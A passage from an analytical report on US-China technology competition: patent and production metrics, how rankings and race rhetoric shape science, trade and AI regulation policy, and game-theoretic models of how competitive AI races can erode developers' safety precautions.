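| Advanced nuclear technology | 2,400 | 70 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

American patents are more likely than average to be highly cited in all four fields, but this advantage has shrunk in every field except biotechnology. In biotechnology, 3.1% of American patents from 2021 were among the 1% most cited, compared with 1.2% of Chinese patents and 1.2% of EU patents.

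Comparing countries by the share of their patents in the most-cited 1% puts China at a mathematical disadvantage because it holds so many patents. The world average is 1% by definition, so a country with 75% of all patents can have at most 1.33% of them in the top 1%. At its 2024 share of AI patents, China could not match America's 1.7% even if it held every patent in the top 1%.

Few Chinese inventors obtain patents in the United States, which is a better sign that many Chinese patents have limited value. In 2024 Chinese inventors received 64% of biotechnology and medical patents worldwide but less than 5% of those granted by the American patent office. Trade tensions may explain part of the gap, and a company that sells only in China does not need an American patent. But a foreign patent costs money, so owners are likely to seek one mainly for inventions they expect to sell abroad.

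A good patent may never become a product. The National Science Board cites an analysis of an American small-business research programme and the Department of Defense, which found evidence of commercial use for only 21.5% of patents. American companies consider trade secrets more important than patents for protecting what they know, so some of the most valuable technology appears in neither papers nor patents.

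### Factories and software

Production figures show more directly who earns a living from technology. The National Science Board measures value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the materials, energy and services it buys in. In industries that spend heavily on R&D, this came to $11.7 trillion worldwide in 2024:

| Share of world value added, 2024 (%) | United States | China | European Union |
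|---|---|---|---|
| High-technology manufacturing | 21 | 31 | about 18 |
| Knowledge-intensive services | 43 | 11 | 19 |
| Both together | 28 | 25 | 18 |

China's manufacturing is worth $2.4 trillion, twice as much as in 2012. The United States still leads in aerospace, pharmaceuticals, medical instruments and weapons, and produces 75% of the world's value added in software publishing. These figures are not adjusted for purchasing power, so they probably understate how much China makes.

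Neither China nor the United States needed a lead in research to gain one in production. China has been the largest exporter of high-technology goods since 2008 and the largest manufacturer of them since 2011, but it passed the United States in research papers only in the late 2010s. The United States became the largest economy while Germany still led in science. In both cases an industrial power became a scientific one, perhaps because industry paid for universities and employed their graduates. Research may well help to sustain a lead in production.

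The division between goods and services also matters for military power. A country at war needs software, but it also has to replace ships, drones and ammunition. China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and its shipyards are a military asset even though shipbuilding is an old industry that would not now count as a leading sector under any theory.

### Aircraft engines and chip machines

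A country can be far ahead in research on a technology without leading in the products, as China is with aircraft engines. According to ASPI's technology tracker, China published over four times as much high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines as the next country. Yet its C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, uses engines from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France. When the United States suspended export licences for those engines for several weeks in 2025, China had no certified engine of its own to replace them.

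The difficulty lies mostly in manufacturing. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so makers grow each blade as a single crystal and run fine cooling channels through it. Companies learn to do this reliably over decades of production and failure, and publish little of what they learn. Regulators and airlines then want evidence from thousands of hours of running.

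The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, since ASPI's category includes engines for hypersonic flight, which have little to do with airliners. China has also made progress with military engines, and its J-20 fighter, which first flew with Russian engines, now has Chinese ones. The papers may be an early sign of better products, but they are a badly misleading measure of current strength.

Europe has more power in advanced chips than counts of papers or patents suggest. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. Their mirrors come from the German company Zeiss. TSMC and its competitors depend on these machines for their most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them to China.

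Patent counts and production figures do not show which countries can make the most advanced chips. Inventors in China received about 21,000 of the world's 44,000 semiconductor patents in 2024. The National Science Board also ranks China first in production, with 30% of value added, ahead of Taiwan with 22% and the United States with 19%, but its category includes circuit boards and simple components as well as the most advanced processors.

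The United States kept some power over the technology, even though the company that sells it, ASML, is Dutch. American national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s, with money from Intel and other chip companies, and ASML makes its light sources in California. This gives Washington a say over exports.

ASML's position could also weaken. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

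### What each theory would mean for AI

If leading-sector theory is right about AI, a government should try to keep its companies at the frontier and stop their discoveries from reaching rivals. It would restrict exports of advanced chips, guard trade secrets and concentrate money on the best laboratories. A seven-month lead would be worth defending if companies could turn it into profits before others caught up.

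If Ding is right, a lead of that length matters little, because the large gains will come over decades and go to the country that applies AI most widely. The government should then train many more people to adapt AI to hospitals, farms and small companies. It should also welcome foreign students, and Ding calls turning Chinese students away self-destructive. Chip restrictions would still have some effect, because companies need chips to run AI models as well as to train them.

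Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI, since it had more software engineers across its economy and its companies had adopted earlier digital technology more fully. China has since set national targets for the use of AI under its AI Plus policy, which is close to what Ding's theory recommends. Targets are easier to set than to meet, however, and the available figures do not show which economy is ahead:

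| | Share using AI | Date | What the survey covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Census Bureau) | about 18% | End of 2025 | Businesses with employees; use in any business function |
| European Union (Eurostat) | 20% | 2025 | Businesses with at least 10 employees |
| China (SAS, a software company) | 83% | 2024 | Organisations whose managers answered a survey; generative AI only |

The American and European figures are too close to rank, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest businesses, which use AI least. The American figure was about 10% a few months earlier, before the Census Bureau broadened a question that had asked only about using AI to produce goods and services. Within Europe, the share ranges from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

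The Chinese figure is not comparable with either. The same SAS survey found that 65% of American organisations used generative AI, at a time when the Census Bureau found that about 5% of American businesses used AI of any kind. China publishes no equivalent official survey. The SAS results are weak evidence that large Chinese organisations were quicker than American ones to try generative AI, but they provide no information about the millions of small businesses on which Ding's theory depends.

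None of these surveys measures how much difference AI makes. A company that uses a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that has redesigned its factory. Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable, says more generally that governments have to decide what counts as successful uptake and may overstate it.

AI could also break the historical pattern. Engineers are central to Ding's theory because people had to adapt steam engines, electric motors and computers to each new use. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might do this work itself. AI agents already write much of the software at leading AI companies. If they can also adapt AI to the needs of other businesses, a country's supply of engineers will matter less, and its access to chips, electricity and the best models will matter more. Rivals, which have had decades to catch up in the past, could then have much less time. Neither theory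 covers the extreme case, in which the first country to build superhuman AI gains a decisive advantage before others can respond.

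## What rankings and race language do to policy

Theories of national power imply quite different technology policies, but governments seldom choose between them on the evidence. Officials often take targets from published rankings and defend policies as necessary to beat a rival. Rankings and race language can both change policy, but it is hard to say by how much, because most policies have several causes.

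### Rankings as political pressure

The best evidence that rankings change policy comes from outside science. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) examined whether countries made all forms of human trafficking a crime in response to the US State Department's annual trafficking report, which has graded other governments' efforts in tiers since 2001. Fewer than 10% of countries had done so when the reports began, and about 70% had by the early 2010s.

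In any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as countries not yet in it. The estimates allow for civil liberties, women's share of seats in parliament, what neighbouring countries had done and whether the country had ratified the UN treaty on trafficking. The worst grades had the largest effect:

| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law, relative to ungraded countries |
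|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Kelley and Simmons describe three ways a grade can influence a government. Campaigners and voters use it against the government, ministers feel embarrassed in front of their peers, and investors or donors react to it. Pakistan's interior ministry, for example, put out a press release crediting its minister with getting the country off the watch list.

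Kelley and Simmons accept that their statistics cannot prove causation. The United States could also cut aid to countries with bad grades on trafficking, although it rarely did, and the amount of aid a country received had little effect on the results. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Trafficking carries a moral stigma that publishing too few papers does not, and Kelley and Simmons leave open whether rankings work as well on less emotive subjects.

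The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index is closer to a science ranking in this respect. It ranked countries by how quick and cheap their regulations made it to run a company. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) collected 2016 news stories in which senior officials of 26 countries discussed the index. Officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to a particular rank. Russia, which was 120th in 2011, aimed to be 20th by 2018.

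More than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries rose by 11 places on average, while the others fell by 13. The countries with committees also gained nearly twice as many places per reform as the others, which suggests that they chose reforms partly for their effect on the score.

Publishing the ranks seems to have had a modest effect of its own. After the World Bank began ranking all countries in 2006, the cost of starting a business and the number of procedures involved fell faster than the existing trend. The time and capital required did not clearly fall faster.

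Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, who all read the same economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group told 130th was about one point less willing to recommend investing than either of the other groups. The higher rank brought little benefit, as the group told 30th did not differ significantly from the group that saw no rank.

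The index was a poor guide to what companies experienced. Other researchers compared it with surveys of firms and found that the formal rules it measured had little to do with how long permits really took. An index that can change policy also gives people a reason to manipulate it. In 2021 the Bank abandoned the index after investigators found that staff had improperly altered the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

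### Cash for papers in China

Besides setting targets, Chinese universities paid scientists for each paper they published in a journal covered by the Web of Science. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) traces the practice to the physics department at Nanjing University, which began paying $25 a paper around 1990. Nanjing led China's universities in indexed papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied the payments.

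Quan and colleagues collected 168 payment policies from 100 universities. The amounts ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from about $26,000 in 2008 to $44,000 in 2016, and less prestigious universities paid the most:

| Average payment in 2016 | *Nature* or *Science* | *PNAS* | *PLOS One* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 elite universities | $38,846 | $2,704 | $401 |
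| Next 73 universities | $53,823 | $4,113 | $783 |
| All others | $63,187 | $5,488 | $1,661 |

A professor's average salary was about $8,600 a year, adjusted for purchasing power. The payments are converted at market exchange rates, so this comparison understates their value relative to salaries.

Scientists responded to the incentive. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of all the rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009. Most policies paid only the first author, which gave Chinese scientists a financial reason to insist on being listed first. This may slightly inflate China's standing in studies that credit each paper to its first author's country.

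Quan and colleagues call the payments successful because China's output soared, but they did not test whether the payments caused the increase. China's research spending rose 33-fold between 1995 and 2013, while its indexed papers rose 17-fold, so more research money alone might explain the growth. By 2016 many universities had cut or stopped rewards for papers in minor journals and raised those for papers in prestigious ones, much as governments were turning their attention from total papers to highly cited ones.

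In February 2020 China's science and education ministries banned the payments and told universities not to hire or promote people solely for their number of papers. China Daily's *China moves to change paper reliant academic evaluation system in universities* reports that the education ministry wanted to end an "excessive and distorted reliance" on indexed papers. Public anger over how coronavirus findings were published also affected the timing. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that Chinese scientists had published early evidence of human-to-human transmission in an American journal, where local health workers learned of it. The new rules required researchers to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals.

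Research universities had until 31 July to comply, and institutions that kept rewarding indexed papers would lose funding for special projects. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) quoted Futao Huang, a higher education specialist, who feared that Chinese universities would fall in international rankings if they published less.

China's indexed papers reached a record 590,649 in 2020, the year of the ban on cash bonuses for publishing. Scientists had begun much of that work before the ban, but output has grown a great deal since. Shu and colleagues found that some universities had replaced the cash with points for each paper, which staff could convert into salary at the end of the year. Sixteen provinces issued their own versions of the rules, but none named an alternative way to judge research. The education ministry still used indexed papers to decide which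 universities should get extra money, so a university that stopped rewarding papers risked losing far more than it saved on bonuses.

### Japan's targets

Japan has set itself science targets for decades, with mixed results. In 2001 the government aimed for 30 Nobel prizes in 50 years, and in 2013 it aimed for ten universities in the world's top 100 within a decade. Ten years later, two Japanese universities were in the top 100 of the Times Higher Education ranking.

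*Japan's Plan*, an article on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, reports that Japan's latest aim is to rise from 13th to third in highly cited papers and reach the top four in WIPO's innovation index, both by 2035. Britain, now third in highly cited papers, publishes nearly two and a half times as many of them as Japan.

Some Japanese officials wondered whether Japan's low rank merely reflected the tendency of researchers in China and developing countries to cite one another. JST, the government's science agency, reported a recount that used only citations from G7 and OECD members. Japan still fell, from fourth place 20 years ago to eighth and then 11th. Toshiko Abe, then science minister, responded by calling for more secure basic funding for research.

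In 2026 Japan's cabinet approved a five-year plan for 180 trillion yen of research spending, a third of it from the government (JST, *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan*, 2026). The rankings gave ministers an argument for this spending. But the plan also ties science more closely to national security, which would be a motive for spending even if nobody ranked countries. If universities come under pressure to reach third place, some will find it easier to encourage researchers to cite their compatriots than to make more discoveries.

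### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1958 to 1961 is the best-known case of a country racing to close a gap that did not exist. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, two months before Sputnik. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. These figures were estimates of what Soviet factories could build, but many people took them for a forecast.

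The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy flights, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights.

In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had many more.

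Kennedy, by then president, continued the build-up anyway. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and built 41 missile submarines. The government knew the estimate was mistaken before it settled on those numbers, so the mistake cannot fully explain them. The Air Force had wanted several thousand missiles. Years of alarm had made a smaller force very hard to defend in Congress, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reportedly thought that Congress would not accept fewer than about a thousand. The build-up also made the contest more dangerous, since Khrushchev placed missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead.

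Estimates of China's published AI models rest on much better evidence than the estimates of 1958 did, because anyone can download and test many of the models. Claims about what China might be building in secret are closer to the 1958 estimates.

### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The official reason was that China could use the chips to design weapons and improve military surveillance and intelligence. Jake Sullivan's call three weeks earlier for "as large of a lead as possible" is good evidence that the Biden administration also cared about relative position. The administration tightened the rules in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just within the limits, and again in 2024.

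The Trump administration has used stronger race language, but its policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| May 2025 | Cancels a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, with 15% of the revenue going to the government |
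| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25% share |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department changes its rules to allow H200 sales case by case |

Both sides of this argument cited the race with China. Supporters of strict controls said that China was short of computing power, so every sale would narrow the American lead. David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that if American companies withdrew, Huawei would take over the Chinese market and then compete abroad. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

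The same aim can justify both banning and selling chips, so it cannot explain why the government switched from one to the other. Trade talks and money explain the switch better. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip in negotiations with China, which was then limiting exports of rare earths. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the change, and the government stood to receive part of the revenue.

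### China's controls on rare earths and AI

Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them, citing national security and non-proliferation. Later that year, the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days after that, in October, China added five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths.

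Trump and Xi agreed at the end of October to suspend these latest measures for a year. The timing suggests that China used rare earths mainly for retaliation and bargaining. If its purpose had been to keep strategic materials from a rival's armed forces, it would have had little reason to relax the rules after three weeks in exchange for trade concessions.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI itself. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, banning 14 and restricting 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need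 permission to deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet.

News outlets give at least three explanations for China's draft revision of its export controls. Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes analysts who say that China now exports technology as well as importing it and must stop core technologies from leaking. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne links the revision to competition with Washington.

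Trade bargaining is another possible motive. The draft appeared soon after Xi visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, who thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate.

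The contents of the list fit the first explanation best. Only 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI, while 12 concern solar power, which China already dominates. A wish to keep valuable know-how at home would explain the solar entries, which a government worried only about the AI race would have little reason to include. Both motives could apply to the AI entries. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, pointed out that export control usually means requiring a licence rather than banning exports.

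### The China argument against regulation

American technology companies have warned for years that regulating them would help China. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Applied to AI, the argument is that safety rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so the United States loses its lead.

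The second of these claims is partly wrong. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to register many public generative AI services and submit them to security assessments before launch. While following these rules, the companies have come within months of matching the most advanced models. But the assessments are largely about political content, so the burden they place on Chinese companies is a poor guide to the burden other rules would place on American ones. The argument is much more plausible against a rule that delays every new model by six months than against one that requires companies to publish their safety tests.

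Race language has featured heavily in attempts to override US state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Supporters said that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and give China an advantage. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many Republicans opposed it, including some who took China seriously as a rival, because they wanted states to be able to protect children and consumers.

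In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. His order invoked American dominance, but companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a single, lenient national law. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that a new industry group, Build American AI, would spend millions on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry.

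The group later paid people to present China as a threat. WIRED reported in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (2026) that a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers had posted a video in April calling for investment in American AI. She labelled it an advertisement but did not name the sponsor, Build American AI. Other influencers received suggestions to discuss the risks Chinese AI posed to jobs, privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. A blog post, *The Influence Machine*, puts the offer at $5,000 a video. One sample script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency was looking for women who posted about family life and had left-of-centre audiences.

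The campaign's backers evidently expect the message to work, but none of these reports measures whether it changed anyone's mind. Surveys offer only indirect evidence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no difference.

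The same study included an experiment on which forms of regulation people prefer, but it did not test the effect of describing AI as a race. Such a test would show some respondents an article about competition with China and others a neutral one, then ask both groups about the same rule. Until there is good evidence of this kind, one can say only that the public in both leading AI powers favours regulation despite years of talk about a race.

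### Europe's retreat on the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest duties, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed to a delay.

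The official reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the detailed technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and several countries had not yet appointed regulators. This is a good reason for a delay, regardless of one's view of the race.

That explanation fits the rest of the proposal less well. The Commission also wanted to drop a general duty on companies to train their staff in AI and to give more firms the lighter treatment reserved for small ones. It justified these changes as a way to cut costs and improve competitiveness. Mario Draghi had called for a pause in the high-risk rules, as had the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Airbus. They worried about the cost of complying as well as about Europe falling behind.

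American pressure may also have contributed. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris in February 2025, and in the same week the Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. It said, correctly, that there was no prospect of agreement among member states. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Fear of losing the AI race was therefore one of several reasons to loosen the Act, and probably not enough by itself.

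### Calling for dominance while cutting science

Race language does not dictate policy, and a government that wants to dominate technology may still try to cut research spending. In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research outside medicine, by 57%. It also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, by about 40%. Officials cited waste and research they considered ideological.

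Congress rejected most of this. It cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by about 3% and gave the National Institutes of Health slightly more than before. But the administration had already cancelled thousands of grants, and the government's research budget had shrunk in 2025. In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, although foreign students earn most of the computer science doctorates at American universities.

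The administration's defenders could answer that it had a narrower race in mind. Its budget request protected AI and quantum research, and the administration expected private companies to build the most important technology. This makes the cuts less contradictory, but AI companies depend on universities for researchers, and a cut to mathematics or physics may leave them with fewer a decade later.

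Washington could also weaken American science by restricting cooperation with other countries if it makes the error Wagner and Cai describe, mistaking the loss of the country's role as a go-between for a general decline.

Opponents of the cuts also used race language. Universities and members of both parties told Congress that China was increasing its research spending while America reduced its own. This may have helped save the budgets, but many of those members also had universities in their districts that stood to lose money.

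## How a race can make AI less safe

Companies and governments often argue that they cannot slow down because a rival would overtake them. If every competitor reasons this way, all may take risks they would prefer to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known mathematical account of this problem for AI. In its model, teams that all fear a disaster may still cause one, and the danger depends largely on how close the race is and how much each team minds losing.

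### A race with one winner

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI affects everyone. It works well with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

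Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

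1. It can give up the race. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*. It values its own success at 1, so it can expect almost *s* − *d*.

The follower gives up if overtaking is worth no more than conceding:

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

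The leader can therefore take precautions up to *d*/*e* and still win. It has no reason to take fewer, because that would only make a disaster more likely, and it cannot take more than 1. So it chooses the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower's expected value is 0.25 from conceding and nearly 0.3 from overtaking, so it would cut its precautions and win. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead, both choices are worth 0.2, and the follower has nothing to gain by racing.

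The follower never wins in this model, but its threat to overtake limits how careful the leader can be. Doubling the lead reduces the chance of disaster as much as halving the enmity between the rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, either change lowers that chance from 80% to 60%.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

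They compared three situations. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, as when nobody can tell which approach to AI will work. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, every team knows everyone's. The figures below follow from their formulas with µ = 2:

| Chance of disaster (%) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
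| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |

The reason extra teams are dangerous is easiest to see when nobody knows anything. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, by an amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is *xse*/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens in one race out of *n* when there are *n* equal teams, so its expected loss is *x*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes fewer precautions.

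When every team knows the others' capabilities, extra teams make the race closer and so more dangerous. With µ = 2, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Extra teams reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

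Knowledge of the teams' capabilities is dangerous for a similar reason. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks with safety, since it would rarely win by being careful. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from two strong teams that discover they are nearly level. Knowing more also hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and gives a formula for the average team's expected payoff. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the payoff falls from 0.5 when no capabilities are known to 0.29 when all of them are public. A windfall clause is a promise to share any enormous profits from AI, which would lower enmity by giving the losers a stake in the winner's success.

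Armstrong and colleagues' summary overstates what their formulas show about how teams' knowledge affects safety. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own, but it is sometimes lower when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams, and enmity and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public.

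### What this implies for published rankings

In the model, a ranking can turn teams' private knowledge of their own capability into public knowledge. This raises the danger in the table from 33% to 42% for two bitter rivals, but hardly at all for five teams. The danger rises more when teams first learn their own capability, which AI companies mostly do from their own tests.

The size of the gap a ranking shows probably matters more than the ranking's existence. A narrow gap forces the leader to cut precautions that a wide one would allow. An analyst who says the gap between American and Chinese models has closed, when other tests put it at several months, may therefore do harm if governments believe the claim. The earlier missile gap suggests that they might. Rankings by papers or patents should have less of this effect, because they are weak evidence of who could build a particular system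 first.

A wide gap could also make development less safe if the follower gambles instead of giving up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) found that players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development. The players were not running AI companies, so this is only suggestive. But a competitor can also learn from a published ranking that it is behind, and the Armstrong model assumes that it will then calmly compare the odds.

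There is some historical evidence that a race may not slow down when one side learns that its rival is less of a threat than it feared. Late in 1944, it became clear that the Manhattan Project had no serious German rival, but Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

### What changes when the rules change

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses once, the team with the highest score always wins, and the winner takes everything. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of their results are more hopeful.

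Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that adopt a dangerous military technology. In their model, a lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more "decisive" if a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. Suppose one state's performance is 55 and the other's is 45. If their chances of winning are proportional to performance, the leader wins 55% of the time. If their chances are proportional to the tenth power of performance, the leader wins 88% of the time.

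Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in capability is more likely to win. Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if states discover that they are far apart and relax, or increase it if they discover that they are close and abandon safety. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races. *Racing to the Precipice* models the most decisive race possible, in which the slightest lead always wins. Its warning about information therefore applies best to a contest in which the first powerful AI determines the final winner, and poorly to ordinary competition for customers or military advantage.

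*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose when to deploy a risky technology and can learn to make it safer by waiting. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind (the laggard) is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. It is much less certain to hold back if the two states are bitter rivals and it is strong. This suggests that helping a hostile laggard catch up is dangerous, but so is making it more hostile by trying to hold it back. The effects on capability and hostility could cancel out, and a model cannot show which is larger for any actual policy.

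Unlike the teams in these models, companies sell products during the race and can lose customers if people discover that they cut corners. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which each team chooses in every round to be safe or unsafe. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as its one safe rival gets 60% of the market. But if the public finds out, the unsafe team gets nothing for that round. If the chance of that is above one in six, its average share falls below the 50% it would have had by being safe. This calculation leaves out the final prize and the direct cost of precautions, both of which favour cutting corners.

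Han and colleagues found that when a race can be won quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. In a longer race, more risk-taking is better under some conditions, and a rule that always enforced caution would do harm. Private and public interests conflict only in certain ranges of risk, so the researchers warn against regulating blindly. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), found less conflict when a few well-connected teams influence many others, because careful behaviour by those few can spread.

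### When is it rational to race?

The game in Domingos and Han's experiment shows how the answer depends on the risk. Two companies play for nine rounds on average, without knowing when the race will end. In each round, each company earns 1.0 if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which they split if they tie. A company that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*.

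If both companies are always safe, each can expect 9 × 1.0 + 50 = 59. A single unsafe company can expect (1 − *p*) × (9 × 2.4 + 100), or (1 − *p*) × 121.6, and leaves its careful rival with 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If both are unsafe, each gets (1 − *p*) × 68. Comparing these amounts gives four cases:

| Risk of losing everything | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Be unsafe, which also suits both companies |
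| 13% to 52% | Be unsafe, although both would gain if both were safe |
| 52% to 92% | Do whatever the other company does |
| Above 92% | Be safe |

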